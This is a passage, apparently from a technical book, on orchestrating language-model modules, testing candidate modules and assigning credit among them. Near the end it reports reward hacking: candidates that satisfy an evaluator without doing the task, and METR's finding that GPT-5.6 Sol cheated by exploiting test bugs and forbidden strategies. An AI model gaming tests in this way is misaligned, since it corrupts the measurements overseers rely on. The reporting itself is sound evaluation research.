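AOrchestra decides on each sub-agent after receiving the previous one's result, whereas the Conductor normally writes the whole workflow before anything runs. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained this 7-billion-parameter model at Sakana AI and describe it in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025). It produces three equal-length lists that specify the model for each step, that model's instructions, and the earlier results it may see. In one example, a programming problem about arrays, the Conductor assigns model 2 to devise an efficient algorithm and then model 0 to write it in Python, with model 2's answer in view. The models are identified only by number, so the Conductor cannot use prior knowledge of a model such as GPT-5 and has to learn by trial what each one does well.

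During training, a workflow earns a reward of 0 if the program cannot read the lists, 0.5 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. The Conductor writes 64 workflows for each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nielsen and colleagues trained it on only 960 problems. Although the reward does not penalise extra steps, the trained Conductor used about three on average, out of a permitted five, and fewer on easy questions.

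In one comparison with other systems, each model had a strict limit on how much it could write and reason. On four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming, the Conductor averaged 72.4% at about 2.4 cents a question. The best single model averaged 64.1%. Mixture-of-Agents, which asks every model and merges the answers, averaged 62.1% at 4.9 cents, while RouterDC, which sends each question to one model, averaged 52.4% at 0.6 cents.

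Without the cap, the Conductor's lead over the best single model on the same four benchmarks shrinks from about 8 points to about 1. This suggests that under the cap, dividing a problem among several calls partly made up for the limited room for thinking in each call. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions that the Conductor had not trained on, it scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8% for the best single model.

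Nielsen and colleagues also ran tests that help separate the effect of control from the strength of the models. They restricted the Conductor to GPT-5 on three benchmarks outside its training. It averaged 69.8%, compared with 68.6% for GPT-5 alone and 72.9% for the Conductor with its full choice of models. Better workflows for one model therefore added about 1 point, and choosing among models added about 3. The larger gain still depends on control, because the Conductor has to pick the right model for each job, but it also requires other models to have strengths that GPT-5 lacks.

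The Conductor's training mattered most on the kind of task it had practised. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the same orchestrating role and a choice of three strong models, but no training for the role. It matched the Conductor on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, and came within 3 points on BigCodeBench, a programming test. On LiveCodeBench, where the Conductor had trained on an older edition, Gemini scored 70.3% and the Conductor 83.9%.

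A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to pick the same models in the same proportions as the 7-billion-parameter version, mainly the three strongest. This resembles module collapse, but the models were frozen and really differed in ability. The 7-billion-parameter version performed better, which Nielsen and colleagues attributed to better instructions. When they replaced the written instructions with "Solve the user question" and retrained, the LiveCodeBench score under the cap fell from 64.3% to 58.6%, while mathematics scores hardly changed.

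Writing the whole workflow in advance has the same weakness as the 2017 layouts, so Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that can read the result and write a second workflow. On BigCodeBench, this version shifted work away from GPT-5, which was doing unexpectedly badly there, and the score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, a gain of about three questions.

### One request followed through a training objective

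The Conductor's reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator to answer correctly while also keeping costs down and respecting the user's preferences about tools. In each of up to 50 turns, the orchestrator reasons, calls one search tool, program or model, and reads the result.

Suppose a clerk asks which clause of a supplier's contract allows the fuel surcharge on an invoice, and adds, "Contracts are confidential, so search our own server where you can, and keep the cost down." During training, the request comes with a list P of weights between 0 and 1, which here are 1 for local search, correctness and cost, and 0 for web search, other models and speed. The orchestrator receives the clerk's message but not the weights.

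The orchestrator makes several complete attempts at the request. For each attempt τ, the training program records a list M(τ), which contains the number of calls to each tool, whether the answer was right, the cost and the time taken. Cost and time have a minus sign, so that higher is better. The program rescales each entry k to run from 0 for the lowest value among the attempts to 1 for the highest:

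M_norm(τ)[k] = (M(τ)[k] − min[k]) / (max[k] − min[k])

If all the attempts have the same value, the entry becomes 0. The reward multiplies each rescaled entry by its weight and adds the results, but only for attempts that solved the task:

R(τ) = M_norm(τ) · P if the answer is right, and 0 otherwise

The program then works out each attempt's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the average for the group, in standard deviations:

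A(τ) = (R(τ) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Four invented attempts at the clerk's request show the effect.

| Attempt | Local searches | Web searches | Cost | Right? | Reward R | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 cents | Yes | 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75 | +1.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 cents | Yes | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.00 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 cent | No | 0 | −1.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 cents | Yes | 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.00 | +0.54 |

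Finally, training changes the orchestrator's parameters θ to increase

L(θ) = E[min(ρ(τ)A(τ), clip(ρ(τ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A(τ))]

where E is the average over attempts and ρ(τ) is the probability of the attempt under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. "Clip" keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making attempt 1 more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further benefit, so one lucky group of attempts cannot change the orchestrator too much. After the update, attempts like 1 and 4 become more likely, and attempts like 3 become less likely. So do attempts like 2, even though the answer was right. The search tools and the other models stay as they were.

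Under this formula, the two local searches in attempt 1 earn more reward than the single one in attempt 4, whether or not the second search was useful, so the orchestrator has an incentive to make unnecessary calls to a favoured tool. Because no weight can be negative, the reward cannot directly penalise sending confidential text to a web search. Attempt 2 does badly because it made no local searches and cost the most. Every call in an attempt receives the same advantage, including calls that contributed nothing.

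Su and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions, FRAMES has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench tests tool use in conversations with customers. The costs and times are averages per task over HLE and FRAMES.

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3 cents | 2.2 min |
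| Qwen3-8B with basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| The same after ToolOrchestra training | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |

Most of the improvement over the plain 8-billion-parameter model came from access to stronger models. On HLE, access raised the score by 25.9 points, and training added 6.5. Training's clearest effect was to cut cost by two thirds. The average number of calls to GPT-5 per task fell from six before training to 1.6 after.

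Prompting a stronger model, GPT-5, to orchestrate the full set of tools and models did not solve the problem. It scored only 21.2% on HLE, lower than GPT-5 with basic tools. In a separate trial on 300 HLE questions, it sent 98% of its calls to itself or GPT-5-mini, despite instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. Su and colleagues see this as a bias towards related models.

Su and colleagues also replaced most of the models with ones not used in the orchestrator's training, and described the new models to it in words. The trained orchestrator still beat every untrained orchestrator, but its HLE score fell to 22.0% and its τ²-Bench score to 48.8%. It had learned something general about choosing tools, but its scores still depended heavily on which models it could call.

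### Credit for single decisions

In the clerk's example, a wasted search in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the search that found the clause. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates smaller pieces of an attempt. Its orchestrator chooses a milestone, such as "find the contract that was in force on the invoice date", and plans the subtasks for it. It assigns each subtask to an executor, which is a frozen sub-agent, and runs independent subtasks in parallel. When the results come back, the orchestrator chooses the next milestone or answers.

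During training, the system returns to a milestone or a plan, keeps everything that happened before it, tries a different choice from that point, and compares the results. Because the alternatives share a history, a difference in results is more likely to come from the choice, though the executors' randomness still adds noise.

Each decision receives three rewards. The completeness reward is 1 if the milestone or plan is in the right form and can be carried out, and 0 otherwise. The cost reward is positive if the decision led to lower costs than its alternatives. The performance reward depends on how many of the n runs that followed the decision succeeded. If k of them did,

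R_perf = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function, a standard function from probability theory. The result is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one that has failed n times out of n. One success in one run gives 0.83, and four in four give 0.996, because four runs are stronger evidence. Two successes in four runs give 0.92, more than one in one. So the reward measures confidence that a decision is better than a hopeless one, and says less about how much better it is.

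Liu and colleagues standardise each of the three rewards before taking their weighted sum, because adding them first can hide which reward a decision earned. They then train the orchestrator, Qwen2.5-7B, with the same kind of clipped objective that ToolOrchestra uses.

E3-Orch scored highest on all seven benchmarks tested, which covered mathematics, household and shopping simulations, and research questions. It beat the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Every competing system used the same executors, and those with an orchestrator used the same base model for it, so stronger models cannot explain the differences. With 7-billion-parameter executors, E3-Orch scored 20.5% on GAIA and the runner-up scored 17.2%. Replacing the executors with GPT-5-mini, without retraining the orchestrator, raised E3-Orch to 45.7% and the runner-up to 43.1%. Better control therefore added about 3 points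 with either set of executors, while better executors added about 25 points to each system.

E3-Orch also achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per unit of text from the executors, weighted by price. That measure excludes the text the orchestrator writes. When Liu and colleagues removed the cost reward, accuracy fell only slightly, but the executors wrote 24% to 82% more text. Replacing the branching attempts with independent ones lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.2 points, which supports the idea that comparing choices from a shared starting point gives the orchestrator better information.

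The orchestrator's use of executors varied with the task, whereas a collapsed controller would favour the same module for every task. Over training, the share of calls to the cheaper executor rose from 59% to 75% in mathematics and fell from 55% to 32% in the household simulation.

### What freezing the modules buys and costs

All three orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning, and Crawford's controller before them, worked with frozen modules. Freezing gives the controller a stable environment. If local search finds the right clause in 70% of cases, it will keep doing so, and the controller's estimate of that rate stays accurate. When modules are learning too, a call that used to fail may start to succeed, and the controller's estimates go out of date. Freezing also removes the chicken-and-egg problem, because the modules work from the start.

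Training only the controller also takes little compute. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on two graphics processors, although its workers included models whose parameters only OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can change. Anyone who can call such a model over the internet can use it as a module. The provider may still update the model, so it is frozen only in the sense that training the controller does not change it.

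Frozen modules are easier to replace if the controller has learned to use descriptions of them, rather than just memorised which ones are good. E3-Orch could switch to GPT-5-mini because its input describes each executor with a profile that ranks ability and cost. ToolOrchestra varied the available tools and their prices during training. The original Conductor identified its models by number and rarely used the weaker ones, so Nielsen and colleagues had to train it further on random selections of models before it could use a restricted set well.

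The drawback is that the modules cannot adapt to the tasks the controller gives them. On several BigCodeBench questions, GPT-5 as the final checker did not follow the required answer format. The Conductor could not correct this, and succeeded only by giving the checking to a smaller model. If every available module has the same fault, the controller cannot avoid it by switching modules. Crawford and colleagues suggested training the modules and the controller together so that the modules could improve at their tasks, but that would bring back the unstable environment and the risk of collapse.

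## How candidate modules are tested before they are used

When none of the invoice assistant's image readers can handle blurred totals, the company needs a better one and has to test any candidate before relying on it. The usual method is a loop in which a person or program proposes a module and runs it on test cases. An evaluator, which is a procedure that scores outputs, rates the results, and the system keeps, repairs or discards the module. In systems where modules pay one another for their work, those that go bankrupt can be discarded. Language models can now write thousands of candidates, so the quality of the modules that are kept depends heavily on the test.

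### Searching for a better program

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that Google DeepMind built to improve programs in this way. The user supplies a complete but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
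2. A language model receives these programs with their scores and proposes changes to the parent's code.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and runs the new program through the evaluator.
4. Promising programs go into the database with their scores and can become parents.

Testing a candidate can take far more compute than proposing one. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. To avoid wasting that time, the user can set up a cascade of tests, in which a candidate reaches the harder tests only if it does well on the easier ones. The database also keeps a variety of programs, because a search that builds only on the best program so far can get stuck.

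One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using as few multiplications as possible. Since 1969, the best method that also extends to larger matrices had needed 49 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. A program that AlphaEvolve developed found a method that needs 48. In all, AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes. On a separate set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

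In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied the system to 67 problems. Their candidates were mostly search programs. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and its score was the quality of the best object it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore lead to millions of fast trials. On one simple problem, beating the published record cost a few dollars in model calls. The system sometimes performed poorly when the score did not rise smoothly as candidates got closer to a solution.

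A search's score can rise without the search finding a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four frameworks similar to AlphaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines the search had already deleted from the same lineage. They also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only the numerical settings, using 24 calls to the evaluator. For 13 of the 15 programs compared, this tuning matched or beat the final result of the whole run.

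### Checking a skill when it is stored and when it is used

A skill library stores modules that have worked, so an agent can reuse them. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, built its own. A language model wrote each skill as a short program, which Voyager ran in the game, and the model revised the program in response to errors. Voyager stored the skill only after another model call judged that it had done its task.

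GraSP, developed at Tencent (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), filled one of the gaps that Fan and Lan had listed. It checks skills each time it uses them, because a skill that passed once can still fail in a new situation. For each task, it selects up to five skills from a ready-made library, based on the task description and on which skills succeeded in similar tasks. If its confidence in the selection is below 0.40, it ignores the skills and uses ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting.

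Otherwise, GraSP compiles the skills into a graph, a plan that shows which steps depend on which. A language model proposes the steps, and the system checks that each one matches a library skill and has valid arguments. It then adds three types of links. A state link means one step brings about a condition that another needs, a data link means one step's output is another's input, and an order link means only that one step should come first. If GraSP cannot build a valid graph, it again falls back on ReAct.

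For each step, GraSP checks that the required conditions hold, runs the skill, and checks that the expected effect occurred. In one household simulation, the task was to heat a potato and put it on the countertop. The agent found the potato and picked it up, but the heating step failed its first check because the microwave was closed. GraSP inserted a step to open the microwave, tried again and finished the task. This is one of five permitted repairs:

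- change the arguments of the failed step;
- insert a missing earlier step;
- substitute another skill with the effects that later steps need;
- change the links around the step;
- skip the step if the situation already meets the needs of later steps.

By default, a repair may change at most three steps and five links, all within two links of the failure, and each step gets two repair attempts. If both fail, GraSP makes one new plan for the whole task, then resorts to ReAct.

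With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, GraSP scored 80.6 out of 100 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The same model scored 74.9 when it had the skills as ordinary tools and 66.4 with no skills. When Xia and colleagues replaced local repair with a complete new plan after every failure, the score fell to 77.4. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, notes that both methods were allowed the same number of repair attempts in this comparison, but did not necessarily use the same amount of text or number of actions. A language model also judges whether a step had its expected effect, and it may answer "uncertain", so GraSP's checks can be wrong, as Voyager's could.

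### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to the program that makes the proposals. The system started with a simple coding agent consisting of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code.

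New agents went through tests of increasing size. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, an agent first attempted 10 tasks to show that it could still edit code. If it passed, it attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two went on to attempt 200 in total. The system discarded an agent only if it did not run or could no longer edit code. Two of the final winner's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

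The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Its improvements included more precise editing and choosing the best of several attempts. The gains were smaller when Zhang and colleagues either kept the modifying agent fixed or kept only the latest version instead of an archive. One run took about two weeks.

The agents could not change how the system maintained the archive or chose parents. Some successors relax this restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for a clade (an agent and its descendants).

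### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the candidate with the highest test score tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose the company has 20 candidate image readers, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each one on 25 invoices. By chance, some will score above 70% and some below. The standard deviation of one reader's score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 25) = √0.0084 ≈ 0.092

or 9.2 percentage points. If the scores follow a normal distribution and are independent, the highest of 20 is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

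0.70 + 1.87 × 0.092 ≈ 0.87

The winner is therefore expected to score about 87%, although it is no better than the others. (An exact calculation, which accounts for scores moving in steps of one invoice, gives 86%.) With 100 candidates, the multiplier is about 2.51 and the expected best score is 93%. If the candidates tend to fail on the same invoices, the exaggeration is smaller because their scores differ less.

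The company can correct the estimate by testing the winner on fresh invoices that were not used to choose it. The winner's luck on the first 25 does not carry over, so its expected score is 70% again. With 100 fresh invoices, the standard deviation is √(0.21 / 100), or 4.6 points, so the score will usually fall between 61% and 79%. If the company uses the fresh set to pick the best of five finalists, it needs another set to find out how good that one is.

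The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, fit this pattern. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but 30.7% on the full set. The first agent, which was not chosen for its score, did about equally well on both, at 14.0% and 14.2%. So of the best agent's apparent gain of 24 points over the first, 16.5 were real. With only 50 tasks, ordinary noise could explain the 7.3-point gap between the best agent's two scores, but picking the highest scorer favors agents whose scores were raised by noise.

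Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem in competitive programming. They took the programs that scored highest on public tests and rescored them on private ones. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, the ShinkaEvolve framework lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests even though its public score had risen, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

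Selection error arises when a few test cases stand in for many future ones, as they do for an image reader. AlphaEvolve's matrix result avoids this error because the evaluator measures the method itself rather than its performance on a sample. If a correct method uses 48 multiplications, that count stays the same however many candidates the system tried first.

### Passing alone and failing in the system

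Even a correct estimate of a module's accuracy may not hold once other modules supply its input. Suppose an image reader returns usable text for 95% of invoices, and a field extractor is right on 98% of invoices typed by clerks. Multiplying these rates gives an expected combined accuracy of about 93%. But the reader's usable text still contains broken lines and stray characters, and the extractor is right on only 90% of such text, so the combined accuracy is actually 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

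The controller can also change which inputs a module receives. If it calls a second reader only when the sum check fails, that reader receives mostly blurred and crumpled invoices, so its accuracy on an ordinary sample is a poor guide to its accuracy in use. Improving one module can also cause errors in another, for example when a more accurate reader arranges its text in a way that is new to the extractor.

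Modules that should check each other do so less effectively when their errors are correlated. If two modules that read invoices each get 10% of totals wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of invoices. If both fail on the same blurred scans, they may both be wrong on as many as 10%. Testing them separately doesn't distinguish these cases, because each module is 90% accurate either way.

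Three kinds of test detect different faults.

| Test | What runs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One module, on prepared inputs | Faults inside the module, at low cost | Faults that depend on other modules |
| Whole-system test | The complete system, on complete tasks | Whether the system reaches its goal | Which module caused a failure |
| Replacement test | The complete system twice, with one module changed | What the change does alongside these modules | What it would do alongside others |

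GraSP shows how far a module's results when measured alone can differ from its effect on the system. Local repair recovered from 84.2% of the failures in which a required condition did not hold, compared with 61.8% for complete replanning. Despite this 22-point difference, replacing one method with the other changed the ALFWorld score by only 3 points. Many tasks never needed a repair, and GraSP could fall back on other methods when a repair failed.

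The result of a replacement test depends on the modules that stay in place. Zhang and colleagues ran their first and best agents with different language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's code raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but with o3-mini it raised the score only from 23.0% to 33.0%.

A test of a replacement module should run the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose an assistant handles 180 of 200 invoices correctly with the old reader and 184 with the new one. If the new reader fixed 10 invoices and broke 6, the result changed on 16. If the two readers were equally good, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error, and the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of √16, or 4. A lead of 4 could therefore easily be luck. If the new reader had fixed 4 invoices and broken none, the same lead would be stronger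 evidence, though not conclusive.

### Satisfying the evaluator without doing the task

A search favors whatever raises the score. If the company rated readers only by how often their output passed the sum check, a reader could get a higher rating without reading totals any better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, uses the term "meaningless progress" for candidates that improve the score without improving the solution. Georgiev and colleagues also found that the choice of verifier strongly affected the quality of their results.

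Fresh test cases correct for luck, but a candidate that exploits a fault in the scoring will do just as well on them if the same evaluator scores them. Detecting this takes a different kind of check, such as an independent evaluator or a person who reads the candidate's code. The fault can also compound when a system keeps modifying itself, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations if the benchmark does not measure it. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change.

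The same problem affects tests of finished models. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program, and its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts.

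| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those attempts as failures treats the model as unable to do tasks that it might have completed honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

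METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

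## How a shared result is turned into a reward for each module

The orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning worked with frozen modules, so each task's score could go to the orchestrator, the only part that was learning. If the invoice assistant's reader and extractor are also to learn, each needs a reward that reflects its own effect on the result, but the company has only one score, for the payment as a whole.

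### Giving every module the full score

The simplest method is to give the whole score to every module. This can work with a few modules, but learning slows down as their number grows, because the score each module receives also depends on the behaviour of all the others.

Suppose one module is comparing an old method that always adds 0 points to a job's score with a new one that always adds 1, while every other module independently adds 0 or 1 with equal chance. With nine other modules, their total has variance σ² = 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. If the module tries each method on m jobs, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of √(2σ²/m). For the one-point improvement to be twice that error, m must be 8σ², or 18 jobs. With 99 other modules, σ² is 24.75, so detecting the same improvement takes 198 jobs per method, 11 times as many.

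Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe this as a signal-to-noise problem. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, measured it with simulated agents that collected tokens on a grid, scoring the system by the total value of the tokens collected. When ten agents each received the full score, they got worse at first and then improved slowly. Agents rewarded only for the tokens they picked up did worse than agents moving at random, because they all chased the most valuable tokens. A difference reward, which counts only what an agent adds to the total, brought the system close to the best possible score. With 100 agents on a larger grid, those that received the full score had even more trouble learning, while the difference reward still worked.

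### Difference rewards and Shapley values

The difference reward for module i is the system's score minus the score it would have had without that module:

D_i = G(all modules) − G(all modules except i)

Wolpert and Tumer called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

Suppose modules A and B together score 10, A alone scores 9, B alone scores 4, and a system with neither scores 0. The difference reward is 10 − 4 = 6 for A and 10 − 9 = 1 for B. These add up to 7, not 10, because either module alone can supply the other 3 points, so removing just one module would not lose them.

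The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole score among the modules. Each module's share is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the modules could join the system. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses this calculation for pairs of language-model agents.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 9 | 1 |
| B, then A | 6 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.5 | 2.5 |

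The Shapley values add up to 10. For n modules, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over every group of modules that excludes i, |S| is the size of the group and v is its score. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the modules in S come before i.

A module's difference reward is the amount by which the shared result would fall if that module were dropped. It can mislead when modules duplicate each other. If two image readers each score 10 alone and 10 together, both get a difference reward of 0, even though dropping both would reduce the score to 0. Their Shapley values are 5 each, which add up to the joint score, so the Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed amount, such as a payment for the whole job.

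Shapley values also take far more computation than difference rewards. For n modules, difference rewards require one score for the full system and one with each module removed, or n + 1 in total. Exact Shapley values require a score for every possible group of modules, which means 1,024 groups for 10 modules and over a million for 20. Designers can instead sample some of the orders in which modules could join the group and accept a less accurate result. If the modules are language models, whose output varies from run to run, each score may also need several runs.

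In both methods, the reward depends on how the designer defines the system "without" a module. The invoice assistant cannot run without its extractor, so the designer has to substitute something, such as an empty form or an older extractor. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, note that the score without a module is often hard to obtain when nobody has a formula for the system's score or when a module has information about only part of what is going on. They replace the missing score with a local estimate.

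### When a better reward means a better system

A module that gets better at earning its own reward can still make the system worse. Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" if, when one module changes and the others stay the same, that module's reward and the system's score always rise or fall together.

The full score meets this condition trivially. A difference reward also meets it, as long as the substitute for the module is fixed in advance:

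D_i = G(module's action, others) − G(substitute, others)

The module's action appears only in the first term, so the action that maximises D_i also maximises G. Subtracting the second term removes much of the noise from the other modules.

Tumer and colleagues give a case where an agent's own reward fails the condition. Two agents on a row of squares have two moves each to collect two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 1 can reach only the 10, in two moves. Agent 2 can reach the 10 in one move or the 5 in two. If each agent's reward is the value of the tokens it collects, agent 2 takes the 10, agent 1 gets nothing, and the system scores 10 instead of the possible 15. Under the difference reward, agent 2 earns 5 for taking the 5 but 0 for taking the 10, because agent 1 would have collected the 10 anyway.

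Shapley values can fail too, by rewarding a change that makes the system worse. Suppose module A changes so that it relies less on B, which raises the score it gets alone from 9 to 9.4 but lowers the joint score from 10 to 9.8. A's Shapley value rises from 7.5 to (9.4 + 5.8)/2 = 7.6, while its difference reward correctly falls from 6 to 5.8.

Even in a factored system, the shared result may not improve when several modules change at once. Suppose the image reader writes dates with the day first and the extractor expects the month first. Either module could fix the mismatch by switching, and a difference reward would favour the switch. If both switch at once, the mismatch remains. Modules can also settle on an arrangement that only a coordinated change would improve.

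### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

An outcome reward is given once, when the task ends, while step rewards rate each step. Outcome rewards measure what the company wants, but they provide only one number even for a task with 50 steps. Step rewards give more information, but a module may learn to collect them without helping. For instance, if every valid database search earns a point, the module is also rewarded for useless searches.

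It is also hard to decide which steps deserve blame. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) objects to treating every step after the first error as wrong, because in a system of several agents this would penalise an agent that tries to repair an earlier mistake. In the invoice example, the reader's second attempt would count as a failure even though it found the true total.

A designer can avoid this by rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success. The system can estimate that chance by running the rest of the task many times from the same point. Suppose the chance of a correct payment is 60% when the invoice arrives, 30% after the misreading, 95% after the second reading, and 100% after the correct payment. The step rewards are −0.30, +0.65 and +0.05. They add up to 0.40, which is the final result (1) minus the starting chance (0.60), so extra steps that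 achieve nothing can't raise the total. The drawback is the number of runs needed. E3-Orch's branching attempts, which compare different choices made from the same point, have a similar drawback.

### Credit among language models

Recent experiments with language models have mostly used difference rewards or rewards learned from similar comparisons. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on 7,500 mathematics problems. In each pair, a Thinker writes reasoning that a Solver uses to produce the answer. The Thinker's reward starts from the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone, so the Thinker gets no reward for reasoning that the Solver did not need. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward is a mixture of the joint and solo scores.

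The baseline gave both models the joint score and used the same training algorithm. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems similar to the training problems, the difference reward raised the scores of all four base models by only 1.0 to 2.2 points. The largest gain was from 75.4% to 77.6%. Results on other tests were erratic. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, three of the models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. With a different training algorithm, the difference reward lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%.

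The comparison also slightly favours the difference reward, because that reward used extra computation to score the Solver alone. The gains may be small because the main training algorithm already compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If the Solver's solo score were the same for every attempt, subtracting it would make no difference.

Li and colleagues also tried letting the models rate themselves and each other. To keep the ratings from outweighing the actual result, they limited the ratings' effect on the reward to 0.2, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. On MATH500, this method scored the same as the shared reward or up to 1.4 points higher.

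The gains were larger in a system with a planner and several workers. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, in which Qwen3-8B plays every role under different instructions. The planner divides up a question, and the workers search the web or run code. SHARP computes a difference reward for each worker, not the Shapley value its name refers to. It hides that worker's result and checks whether the final answer is still right. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits. Every role also receives the shared outcome reward and a small step reward for valid tool calls.

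SHARP averaged 32.6 across four sets of research questions, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, the best system trained with a shared reward. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, SHARP scored 50.8% against MATPO's 47.0%, a difference of seven or eight questions out of 200. SHARP's score on MuSiQue also fell to 47.0% when it calculated credit for no workers, which suggests that the credits produced the gain. Calculating credit for all workers nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the system trained this way wrote about 9% less text per question.

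After training, 13.0% of workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. For the remaining 83% or so, hiding the worker's result did not change whether the answer was right. Some of that work was probably useless, but some may have been like that of the duplicate image readers, whose results could replace each other.

Mistakes in the score also carry over into a difference reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives an example in which the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the planner answered accordingly. With the worker's result hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful, which by its own definition means that the anachronistic answer was marked correct. Training on this credit would discourage accurate research.

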